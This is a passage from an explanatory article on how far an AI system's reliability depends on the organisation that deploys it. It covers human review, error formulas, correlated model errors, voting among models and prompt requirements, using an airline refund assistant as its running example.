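# How far the reliability of an AI system depends on the people who deploy it

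## What the claim says and where it comes from

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A bank, a hospital or an airline buys access to a model that another company trained, writes instructions for it, decides which of its own records and payment systems the model may use, and assigns staff to monitor the results. People who work with such systems often say that an AI tool is only as dependable as the organisation that runs it.

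The saying circulates in several versions. Esade's *Why AI is only as safe as the people who implement it*, a business-school article, carries one in its title. *Safe*, a chapter of the book *Trustworthy AI*, has another: AI systems "can only do what designers and operators permit them to do". SAS, which sells analytics software, goes further on its company blog and puts much of the harm that AI causes down to thoughtless or inexperienced people, and not to the technology. (A vendor has an obvious interest in that version.)

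These versions do not all concern the same people. In Caltech's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, a researcher named Yue stresses how much depends on giving an AI system good instructions. The example that follows is a bird recogniser trained only on pictures of North American birds in daylight. Whoever trains the recogniser picks those pictures, and a nature reserve that buys it never sees them. Advice about "instructions" can therefore apply to the people who train a system or to the people who deploy it.

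### An airline and its assistant

Suppose an airline puts an assistant on its website to rebook flights, cancel tickets and pay refunds. The developer is the organisation that built and trained the model inside the assistant. The operator is the airline, which deploys the system and sets its instructions, limits and checks. European law makes nearly the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the EU AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. The Act also uses the word "operator", but more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Below, "operator" means only the deployer.

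The airline's guidelines are its rules for the system ("pay no refund before confirming the customer's identity") and for its staff ("a supervisor reads every large refund before it goes out"). The rules for the system are mostly in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before any customer types a word. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and passes on its actions. This assistant is an agent because it uses tools to take a series of actions, such as looking up a booking, checking the fare rules and then moving money, while a simpler chatbot only answers. The airline may also run a fraud detector that scores each request and raises an alert when the score is above a set level, called the threshold. Before launch, a cautious airline runs the assistant in shadow mode, on live requests, and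 records its outputs without showing them to anyone.

An AI system's base error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The detection rate is the share of those wrong outputs that a check catches and corrects. The final error rate is the share of cases still wrong after all the checks. This is the rate customers experience, and a short formula links it to the other two. People who check outputs miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having grounds to doubt it.

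### Reliability is not capability

Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under stated conditions, with failure defined beforehand. Engineers have long used the word in roughly this sense for bridges and pumps. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this sense to AI and insist that a reliability claim is meaningless without three things.

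A claim that an AI system is reliable needs a definition of failure. The paper's definition covers unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so an assistant that pays the correct refund without the identity check has failed. An assistant that detects a case it can't handle and passes the customer to a human has succeeded. The claim also needs an operating envelope, which states who will use the system, what kinds of input it will get, which tools it relies on, how far conditions may drift and what hostile behaviour it should withstand. It also needs documented evidence for the exact configuration in use, from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. If the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow changes, the old evidence may no longer hold until someone retests the affected parts.

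The operator controls much of this. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case about an airline chatbot that gave a customer inaccurate information on bereavement fares. A developer cannot know in advance that this airline has bereavement fares, or how much a wrong answer about them matters. The claim is therefore true by definition in a thin sense, because a model's reliability can be measured only for a stated job under stated conditions. That does not establish how much influence the operator has.

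Ordinary benchmarks measure capability, which is what a system can do. They typically report the share of tasks that a model solved on one run in one fixed setting. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability as well. They borrowed four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields: consistency (whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it copes when conditions change), predictability (whether its confidence tracks its success) and safety (how bad its failures are). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a general-assistant benchmark of 165 tasks and on a simulated airline service desk with refunds, booking changes and cancellations. They ran each task five times, with sampling randomness off where the model allowed that. In further runs, they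 reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of one in five, or changed the format of the data.

Their consistency measure shows why accuracy alone misleads. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a given task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Take two agents that both succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of the tasks and never on the others; every task then has *p* equal to 0 or 1, and the agent scores a perfect 1. The other has a 90% chance on every task and scores 0.64. An airline can live with the first agent by sending the hopeless kinds of request to staff. With the second it has nowhere in particular to look. (An agent that fails at everything, every time, also scores 1, so nobody should read this number by itself.)

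Across two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on the service desk and barely at all on the general-assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some still had trouble when the same request was worded differently. On the service desk, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

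These results include only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. More important here, Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that another might produce qualitatively different results. Because they varied the model and not what the operator controls, measuring the operator's influence would require an experiment that does the reverse.

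They remark that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The model and its base error rate are the same in both cases, but the operator decides whether anyone reads the output before it takes effect.

### Ceiling, dependence, verdict

The claim that an AI system is "only as dependable as the people who run it" can mean three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

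Taken literally, the claim is that an AI tool can be no better than its operators. If "better" refers to skill at the task, this is false, since a pocket calculator is better at long division than its owner. A more sensible version is that an organisation's vague instructions and careless testing limit how reliable the system can be, however much the model improves. Because this is a universal claim, a single badly run deployment that became reliable with a better model would refute it.

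The dependence reading makes the more modest claim that operators' practices strongly change error rates. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed, varying the practice and counting the errors. The effect may well differ between practices, with one check having a large effect and another having none, and "strongly" should be quantified.

Another claim, which the SAS blog leans toward, is that failures are the operators' fault. This does not follow from the fact that reliability depends on operators, however large their effect. Suppose the airline could have halved its wrong refunds by having a person read each one. Whether it was at fault for not doing so also depends on what the developer had told it about the model and whether a reader could have spotted the errors, among other things. Nor does a good outcome show that the operators were careful, because a reckless deployment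 may happen to go well. The word "operators" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean the company or the clerk at the screen.

### The people and the machine as one organisation

The best-known academic case for something like the dependence reading is a four-page note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018). Dietterich observes that a human organisation deploys every AI system in use, and argues that powerful technology magnifies human failures as well as design errors. He concludes that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organisation, one that runs hazardous technology with very few accidents.

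The idea comes from a group of researchers, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts among them, who studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid to learn how some organisations avoid disaster. Dietterich lists five attributes from their work:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff assume that failure modes exist which nobody has yet seen. They study every known failure and near miss, and they treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
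- Reluctance to simplify interpretations. The organisation keeps people of varied training, rotates their jobs, and holds frequent adversarial reviews, so that any odd event gets more than one explanation.
- Sensitivity to operations. At all times a small group knows the state of the system in depth and keeps asking whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.
- Commitment to resilience. Teams practise for surprises, which includes improvising and forming new teams at short notice.
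- Under-specification of structures. Anyone can raise an alarm and stop operations, and reports of anomalies spread widely instead of following a fixed path upwards.

Dietterich's main example is face recognition. South Wales Police published results from 15 public events at which the technology picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of the alerts were wrong. Dietterich can easily imagine a police force handling that well, with a person checking each alert and someone regularly vetting the warrant list and the source of the photographs, though he says he does not know what the South Wales force did. But if the same technology were in the body camera of a single officer facing someone believed to be armed, he can think of no procedure that would let the officer tell true alerts from false ones. He concludes that AI should not be deployed where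 the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability.

Dietterich makes demands of operators, but several of the features he wants in AI systems are a developer's job. He wants systems that monitor their own behaviour for anomalies, combine diverse models so that one bad model does less damage, and model their own limits well enough to route a problem to the right person. He also wants them to monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence and to have the power to halt operations.

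The note is weak evidence, though, and Dietterich does not present it as an experiment. The police figures cover a single kind of deployment and do not compare a well-run force with a badly run one. The five attributes come from organisations that researchers picked because they had few accidents. Without a similar study of organisations that had the same habits but still had accidents, it is hard to tell which habits reduced accidents. Dietterich gives a plausible account of what good operators do, but does not measure how many errors each habit prevents.

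### Accidents that good management does not prevent

The high-reliability school was partly a response to what is now called normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, sorts technologies along two dimensions. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that staff cannot make sense of at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Small failures happen in any system, but when a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, some of them will combine in an unforeseen way and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable, however well people ran the plant. *High-reliability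 organizations*, a blog post on the dispute, quotes his summary of Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

Perrow used "operators" to mean the people in the control room. His sentence, as he wrote it, frees them of blame but doesn't address whether the company they worked for was at fault.

He also distrusted the usual remedy of adding warnings and safeguards, because more parts mean more interactions and perhaps new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. If he is right, an operator who adds a second model to check the first, and a dashboard to monitor both, might gain less safety than expected.

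Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply this debate to AI. They describe Perrow's dilemma for managers, in which centralising control reduces complexity but tightens coupling, decentralising does the reverse, and no organisation can do both. High-reliability researchers reply that some organisations manage both by leaving decisions to the people on the spot while holding everyone to a common culture and common goals. Williams and Yampolskiy favour a reconciliation by Shrivastava and colleagues, which considers how organisations change over time. On this account, a well-run organisation does prevent accidents for a while, but over the years its staff find shortcuts and drift away from written procedure without visible harm. Then an emergency requires tight coordination that they no longer know how to provide, and an accident follows. An accident that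 is inevitable in the long run may therefore matter little, because it may not be due until after the system has been retired.

The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, weapon systems and banking among the systems that Perrow's theory covers. An airline's refund assistant seems less hazardous, since there is time to reverse a wrong refund after a customer complains. The theory fits better where AI agents act within seconds on systems that many others depend on. For everyday uses like refunds, Perrow's argument seems to count more against the hope of zero failures than against the idea that good practice lowers the failure rate.

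### Safety as a property of the whole

A third position is that safety is a property of the entire arrangement of technology, staff, incentives and management, rather than of the model or the people alone. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues for this position from the study of disasters. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a standard score for classifiers; the title plays on Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry.) Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so testing the components one by one can't establish that the whole is safe.

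Pan and colleagues give a small-scale example of this. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no single part of the system appears to have failed.

Kroll and colleagues also distinguish safety from reliability, which many people confuse. They cite a healthcare model that selected patients for extra care, using past spending as a stand-in for medical need. The US healthcare system spent far less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. A more reliable version would have made the same mistake more consistently, because its makers had chosen the wrong thing for it to predict.

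Kroll and colleagues agree that organisation matters enormously, which fits the dependence reading of the saying, but they attack the verdict. They argue that companies push hard decisions down onto front-line workers and then blame them when things go wrong, so that a nurse answers for a chatbot's bad drug advice. They are also wary of assuming that a manager can simply install good practice. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect once colleagues saw the dissent as a formality, and a written guideline can fail in the same way.

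They side with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on Perrow's worry that safeguards add complexity. She holds that added controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it, while controls added afterwards tend to stop matching the system. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still. For example, an airline that doesn't let its assistant pay large refunds reduces both risk and complexity.

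Kroll and colleagues concede that hardly anyone has tested whether practices of this kind work. Documentation standards for AI are multiplying, but there is little research on whether they make any system safer. Pan and colleagues concede much the same for agents, calling the recommended disciplines "sound engineering practices rather than controls with quantified effects on field reliability". These are two quite different groups of specialists, and both report this lack of evidence even though they favor good practice.

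### How much different kinds of evidence can bear

The dependence reading is a claim about cause and effect, and some studies can support it far better than others. The strongest are randomised comparisons that use the same model throughout. Researchers take one version of one model, randomly assign cases or staff to two ways of working, and count the errors in each group. Any difference must then come from the way of working or from chance. The usual weakness of these studies is that they are unrealistic. Pan and colleagues point out that most controlled studies of agents use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers built themselves. Their results may not carry over to a busy service desk.

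Before-and-after comparisons rank next. For example, a hospital introduces a review step and compares errors in the months before and after. But staff gain experience and the mix of patients changes over the same period, which can also affect errors. The developer may also update the AI model partway through, in which case the hospital is comparing two different systems.

An association is weaker still. If companies that test more report fewer failures, testing may be the reason, or those companies may be richer or give their systems easier work. More testing can even be associated with more reported failures, since a company that looks harder for errors finds more of them.

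Incident reports can show that a failure is possible, and often how it happens, but they can't give a failure rate because they don't record how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with self-driving cars in California, whose testers had to report both the miles they drove and each exit from autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo recorded 224 exits and Zoox recorded 58, but Waymo's rate per thousand miles was about a seventh of Zoox's (0.083 versus 0.593). For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or number of tool calls, and Pan and colleagues know of no public repository that records it alongside the failures.

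## How an operator's choices enter the error rate

Suppose the airline's assistant decides 10,000 refund requests, and clerks read every decision before the airline pays any money. (All the airline's figures in this section are illustrative.) The assistant gets 500 decisions wrong, so its base error rate is 5%. The clerks catch and correct 300 of the 500, a detection rate of 60%, and the other 200 reach customers. If the clerks also wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 95 errors. Customers then get 295 wrong decisions, a final error rate of 2.95%.

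Write *p* for the base error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of correct outputs that review spoils. The errors that reviewers miss make up *p*(1 − *d*) of all cases, and the errors that they create make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The final error rate *E* is the sum:

*E* = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The developer has the most influence on *p*, but the operator also affects it by picking the job, writing the instructions and supplying the records. The other two terms depend mostly on the operator, who decides who reads the outputs, how long they get for each and what they can look up. The developer can affect these terms too, because an assistant that shows which fare rule it relied on is easier to check than one that gives only a verdict. If a threshold sends only some decisions to the clerks, the formula applies only to those, and the rest go out at their own base error rate.

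### When review makes things worse

Now the airline buys a better model, with a base error rate of 2%. The clerks find errors less often, grow complacent, and catch only 20% of them. They still spoil 1% of the correct decisions.

| Per 10,000 requests | Errors before review | Errors reviewers miss | Errors reviewers add | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, attentive clerks | 500 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
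| New model, attentive clerks | 200 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| New model, complacent clerks | 200 | 160 | 98 | 258 |
| New model, no review | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

With complacent clerks, the final error rate is 2.58%. The airline may well be pleased with this improvement on the old 2.95%, but the error rate would be even lower without the clerks.

Review helps only if *E* is smaller than *p*. Putting in the formula and cancelling *p* from both sides leaves

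*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*

which means that reviewers must remove more errors than they add. Equivalently, *d* has to exceed *f* multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*, and that multiplier climbs steeply as the model improves. For clerks who spoil 1% of correct decisions, the break-even detection rate is 19% when the model errs 5% of the time, 49% when it errs 2% of the time, and 99% when it errs 1% of the time.

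Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition in different notation and points out that, at a base error rate of 5%, reviewers who spoil more than one in 19 correct outputs do net harm even if they catch every error.

The measured examples so far come mostly from language models that review their own answers, and clerks may behave differently. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, five models revised their first answers. They improved 233 and worsened 342, and accuracy fell by 2.1%. The models usually spoiled an answer by "finding" a fault in a correct solution. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, as expected from the break-even condition, because the first answers there contained fewer errors to fix and more correct work to damage.

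Reitich also reworks an older result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score dropped from 191 to 183. Since nine answers were wrong at the start, the review must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones, but the exact number can't be worked out from the two totals. An operator who records only the error rate before and after adding a check likewise can't tell how many correct decisions the check spoiled. In a second procedure, the model left alone every answer that the researchers knew to be right, and the score rose to 195. An airline has no such answer key, but it could approximate one by requiring clerks to cite the fare rule that a decision breaks before they overturn it.

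What a reviewer sees can matter a good deal. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the same model, with the same core instruction and tests, also received material produced by another model, it broke 100. Because the model stayed fixed, the result bears directly on the dependence reading. However, it measures only *f*, because the sample contained no failing programs that the extra material could have helped fix.

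The detection rate may also fall as the model improves, even if the reviewers stay alert. A better model has presumably stopped making the obvious mistakes, and those that remain are harder to spot. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time with two less accurate models. The DeepSeek model corrected 16.7% of its own errors, against 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude. At DeepSeek's rates, review improves accuracy only if it makes fewer than about 1.1% of the correct answers wrong. Counting every noticed error as caught would overstate the benefit of review, because GPT-3.5 noticed 81.5% of its errors but corrected only about a quarter of them.

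### A second check

An operator who thinks catching 60% of errors is not enough may add a second reader. If the second reader also catches 60% of the errors the first one misses, 16% of all errors get past both (40% of 40%).

That multiplication assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that the errors the first reader missed are no harder for the second to catch than any others. Often they are harder, because an error that fooled one careful person probably looks right to another. Two clerks who learned the job from the same manual, for example, may misread the same clause. If the second reader catches only 20% of what the first one missed, 32% of all errors get through, twice as many as if the checks were independent.

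The second reader also spoils some correct decisions. With the old model, the first reading leaves 295 wrong decisions and 9,705 correct ones. A second reader who catches 20% of the remaining errors removes 59 but spoils 97 correct decisions at the usual rate of 1%, so the airline ends up with 333 errors, more than it had with one reader. If the second reader catches 60%, it ends up with 215. To find out which situation it is in, the airline has to give both readers the same cases and see whether they miss the same ones, rather than test each reader separately.

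### How often models share a mistake

An operator can look for independence by having one company's model check the output of another's, or by asking several models the same question and taking the majority answer. Whether this works depends on how often different models make mistakes on the same questions, which researchers have measured in several settings.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, the two picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On the second, which had 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures.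 When one model marked another's answers, it accepted mistakes it would have made itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself. An operator who uses one model to check another therefore gets a lower *d* than the checking model's accuracy would suggest.

Random choice is a rather weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and two models could fall for the same one without having anything special in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by estimating from other models how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, it scores each pair on shared errors, with 0 for chance and 1 for the maximum. It also measures how similar two models' writing is by how much a compression program saves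 when it compresses their answers together. The average shared-error score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so differences between models seem to help, but the most different pairs still shared mistakes more often than chance. Sorting the pairs by the meaning of their answers made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139), which suggests that an operator can't pick a good second checker just by noticing that it tends to give different answers to open questions.

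*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher error correlations for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event that surprises one forecaster is likely to surprise the others, but this is also true of people, and their errors are far less correlated.

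Voting among models is less accurate when their errors overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one.

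Manrique and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that majority voting does not help. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy and the vote beat a typical model by almost ten points, so an operator who did not know which model was best would have gained from it. But if 15 models with 75% accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, so the vote achieved less than half of the theoretical gain.

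Some of the hardest questions in that test referred to a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied. Adding more voters doesn't make up for a document that none of them has. The same would be true if an airline's fare rules were missing from its assistant's records, and in that case the operator would be at fault.

### Votes among programs

Software engineers argued about this long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system chooses each output by a vote among the versions. The error rate should be very low if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities, and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

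*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification for a missile-launch decision program. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed an initial screening. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents.

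Voting still helped. Over all possible groups of three programs, average failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for the method. Much of the benefit came from outvoting a single very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the other 47 would average about 173 failures. Outvoting it is still useful to an operator who cannot tell in advance which program is bad. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times because their members shared a fault. The experiment also covers only one specification.

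*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain that voting would have produced if failures were independent, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from the same model, the figure dropped below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so an operator who runs one model five times gets the least from the extra runs.

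### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

These measurements can be used to test a much bolder promise, made in *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) by employees of Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. The paper proposes splitting a job into small actions, running each action several times on different models, and taking the majority answer. It claims that if each run has a 5% error rate, five runs reduce the error rate to 0.11% and 13 runs to 3.4 per million, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing.

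The first figure is the chance that at least three of five runs fail. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly three failures is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², and adding the chances of four and five failures gives about 0.116%. The evaluation covers three business uses, but the paper does not give the number of test cases. An appendix says the error figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so they appear to be calculated rather than counted from observed errors. For 13 runs, the formula gives about 1 error per million, but the paper reports 3.4, which is the industrial standard itself.

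Patel and colleagues offer a bound for correlated errors, under which the error rate is at most (1 − ρ) times the independent rate, plus ρ*p*, where ρ is the correlation. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, so the second term alone is 0.08 × 5%, or 0.4%. With that correlation, the bound guarantees only that 13 runs keep errors below roughly 4,000 per million, more than a thousand times the rate they claim. They say that the method tolerates correlations up to 0.99, but solving the bound for 13 runs gives a limit of about 0.00005.

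Even the 0.08 seems optimistic beside the other studies, although they measure different things on different tasks, so the numbers are not directly comparable. If the airline's votes achieved the 44% that Nogueira and colleagues found for groups of five, a 5% error rate would fall to roughly 2.9%, rather than 0.11%.

Patel and colleagues concede that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share. They also describe a more modest use of redundant runs that still works despite these objections, which is to pass a case to a person when the runs disagree. In one of their examples, a split vote on how serious a security problem was led to a human review. The airline could do the same with disputed refunds, as long as it keeps in mind that a unanimous vote may still be wrong.

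### Fifty steps without supervision

The formula so far treats each decision as a single event, but an agent takes many steps, any of which can go wrong. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *a*, all *m* succeed with probability *a*ᵐ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time, 50 steps about 60% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. An airline that gives 50-step jobs to an agent its vendor calls "99% accurate" should expect mistakes in about two jobs in five.

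Patel and colleagues use this calculation to motivate their method, but they do not test whether steps are independent. The steps may well not be, so the 60% is a reasonable warning but not a forecast. If the same few difficult requests cause most of the errors, failures cluster in those jobs and more of the others finish without errors. An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it. On the other hand, a wrong fare looked up at step three can cause errors in every later step.

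An operator can shorten the stretches in which the agent works unattended, but this does not always raise the success rate. Suppose reviewers check the whole job after step 50, fix 60% of the faulty jobs and spoil 1% of the good ones. Success rises from about 60% to 84%. If they instead stop the agent every ten steps, with the same two rates, success reaches only about 78%, because they have five chances to miss an error or spoil good work. Frequent stops help when reviewers catch more errors in a short stretch than in a long one. If they catch and fix 90% of the faulty ten-step stretches, success is about 91%. Frequent stops also help when a late correction would be useless, for instance because the agent paid a refund at step 12 to a customer who has since closed the account.

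### What is left of the ceiling

The formula allows an AI tool to be better than the people who run it, contrary to the literal ceiling reading. If a clerk working alone would get 4% of refunds wrong and the old assistant alone gets 5% wrong, the two together get 2.95% wrong, because they make partly different mistakes. With the new model and complacent clerks, however, the combination did worse than the model alone.

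Reitich measured both outcomes, with a second model in place of the human. Llama 3.2 and Mistral, two open-weight models, solved the same 500 arithmetic problems and scored 83.8% and 34.6% alone. When Mistral solved the problems again with Llama's worked solutions in view, it scored 85.2%, which is seven problems more than Llama alone and may be luck. When Llama solved them again with Mistral's solutions in view, it corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 wrong that it had previously got right, and its score fell to 67.4%. The only difference between the two pairings was which model gave the final answer, and in a deployment the operator decides that.

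The formula gives more support to the more sensible version of the ceiling reading, in which bad practice limits reliability however good the model becomes. When *p* is zero, the formula reduces to *E* = *f*. If reviewers spoil 1% of a perfect model's outputs, the final error rate is 1%, and the developer cannot lower it. But this limit comes only from the review, so the operator can remove it by stopping the review.

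An unclear instruction is harder to work around because it raises *p* itself. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a few programs failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and they interpreted it differently from the reference program. A more capable model might have asked which interpretation was meant, but if nobody is there to answer, it has to guess. Reviewers who have only the same specification may guess the same way.

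## Instructions written for the system

Almost everything an operator tells a language model reaches it as text. When a customer of the airline sends a message, the harness places it in a longer document, after the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. The model continues the document. If it writes a request to look up a booking, the harness runs the lookup, adds the result and sends the whole document back. This repeats until the model writes a reply for the customer. The model usually has no other memory of the case, so if the harness drops an earlier step from the document, the model continues without that information.

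Coding agents, which write and repair software, often get a context file as well. This is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a team keeps in its repository, the folder that holds its code. It typically contains an overview of the project, the commands that run its tests and the team's style rules. The harness adds the file to the document, either in the system prompt or before the user's request.

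Instructions can fail in several ways, which need different repairs. An instruction may be missing, as when nobody has told the assistant about bereavement fares. It may be ambiguous, like a rule that allows refunds "within 30 days" but doesn't specify whether the count starts at the purchase or the flight. It may conflict with another instruction, as when the prompt requires answers of under 50 words and also a full explanation of the fare conditions. It may be harmful when followed, since an assistant that obeys "never keep a customer waiting" could skip the identity check. Or the model may ignore a clear instruction. Adding rules fixes an omission but also gives the model more rules to overlook.

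### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured both sides of that trade-off. They compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), partly from real prompts found online. Every prompt in the main experiment stated ten of the 20 and omitted the rest, in rotation, so that each requirement was present as often as it was absent. They then scored the outputs against all 20, using scripts and a judging model that agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

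Leaving a requirement out of the instructions reduced compliance with it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for formatting requirements, at 70.7%, and lowest for conditional requirements, at 22.9%. Conditional requirements apply only in some situations, such as a requirement to warn about bad weather.

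Many of an airline's refund rules are also conditional. Prompt writers don't seem to be good at identifying which requirements they need to state, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when no one stated them.

An operator who relies on a model's good habits also depends on the developer to preserve them. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left compliance stable or improved it, but compliance with 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly double the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that a reader could skim, the later of two 2024 versions of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the earlier one. An airline relying on that habit would see its assistant get worse without having changed its instructions.

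### Why not state everything

Writing every requirement into the prompt worked poorly. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. At 85%, an answer violates almost three of the 19 requirements on average.

Compliance fell by more than 5% for 37.5% of the requirements, and for some it nearly disappeared. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%. Some of these requirements conflicted with others in the prompt, but many had no obvious conflict, and Yang and colleagues attribute those losses to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

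Leaving some requirements out of a prompt can improve compliance with the full list. One program tried different subsets of the requirements on Llama 3.3 and kept the one with the best overall compliance, counting the requirements left out. Compliance rose by 3.8%, and the prompts became more than 40% shorter. A second program rewrote the prompts using a separate score for each requirement and raised compliance by 5.8%. Two ordinary prompt optimisers without these scores raised compliance slightly on two tasks and lowered it on the third. So operators seem to need a list of requirements and a way to test each one more than they need a tool that improves the wording.

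The numbers are probably out of date, since the newest of these models are from early 2025 and later ones may well cope with longer lists. Within the study, the reasoning model o3-mini met more of the unstated requirements than Llama did. But even a model that can infer that travellers like to hear about the weather can't infer a particular airline's policy on bereavement fares, which exists only in the airline's own rules.

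### Several agents, several sets of instructions

Some operators divide a job among several agents, such as one that plans, one that writes code and one that checks the code. The operator then has to describe each agent's role separately, which leaves more room for mistakes.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines how such systems break down. Expert annotators read 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of runs, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. The annotators agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model that imitated their judgements then labelled many more traces. The October 2025 revision covers 1,642 traces and assigns 44.2% of the failures to "system design issues", although elsewhere it gives 41.8% and 37.2%.

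The group's newer name is safer than "specification issues", the name in an earlier version, because a system can be poorly designed and still have clearly worded instructions. The old name could lead readers to take the figure as the share of failures that bad instructions cause. An operator also can't work out from a count of labels how many failures would go away if someone rewrote the instructions.

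When Cemri and Pan improved the descriptions of the agents' roles, the success rate rose by 9.4%. It rose more, by 15.6%, when they added a step that verified the work.

### Two experiments with context files

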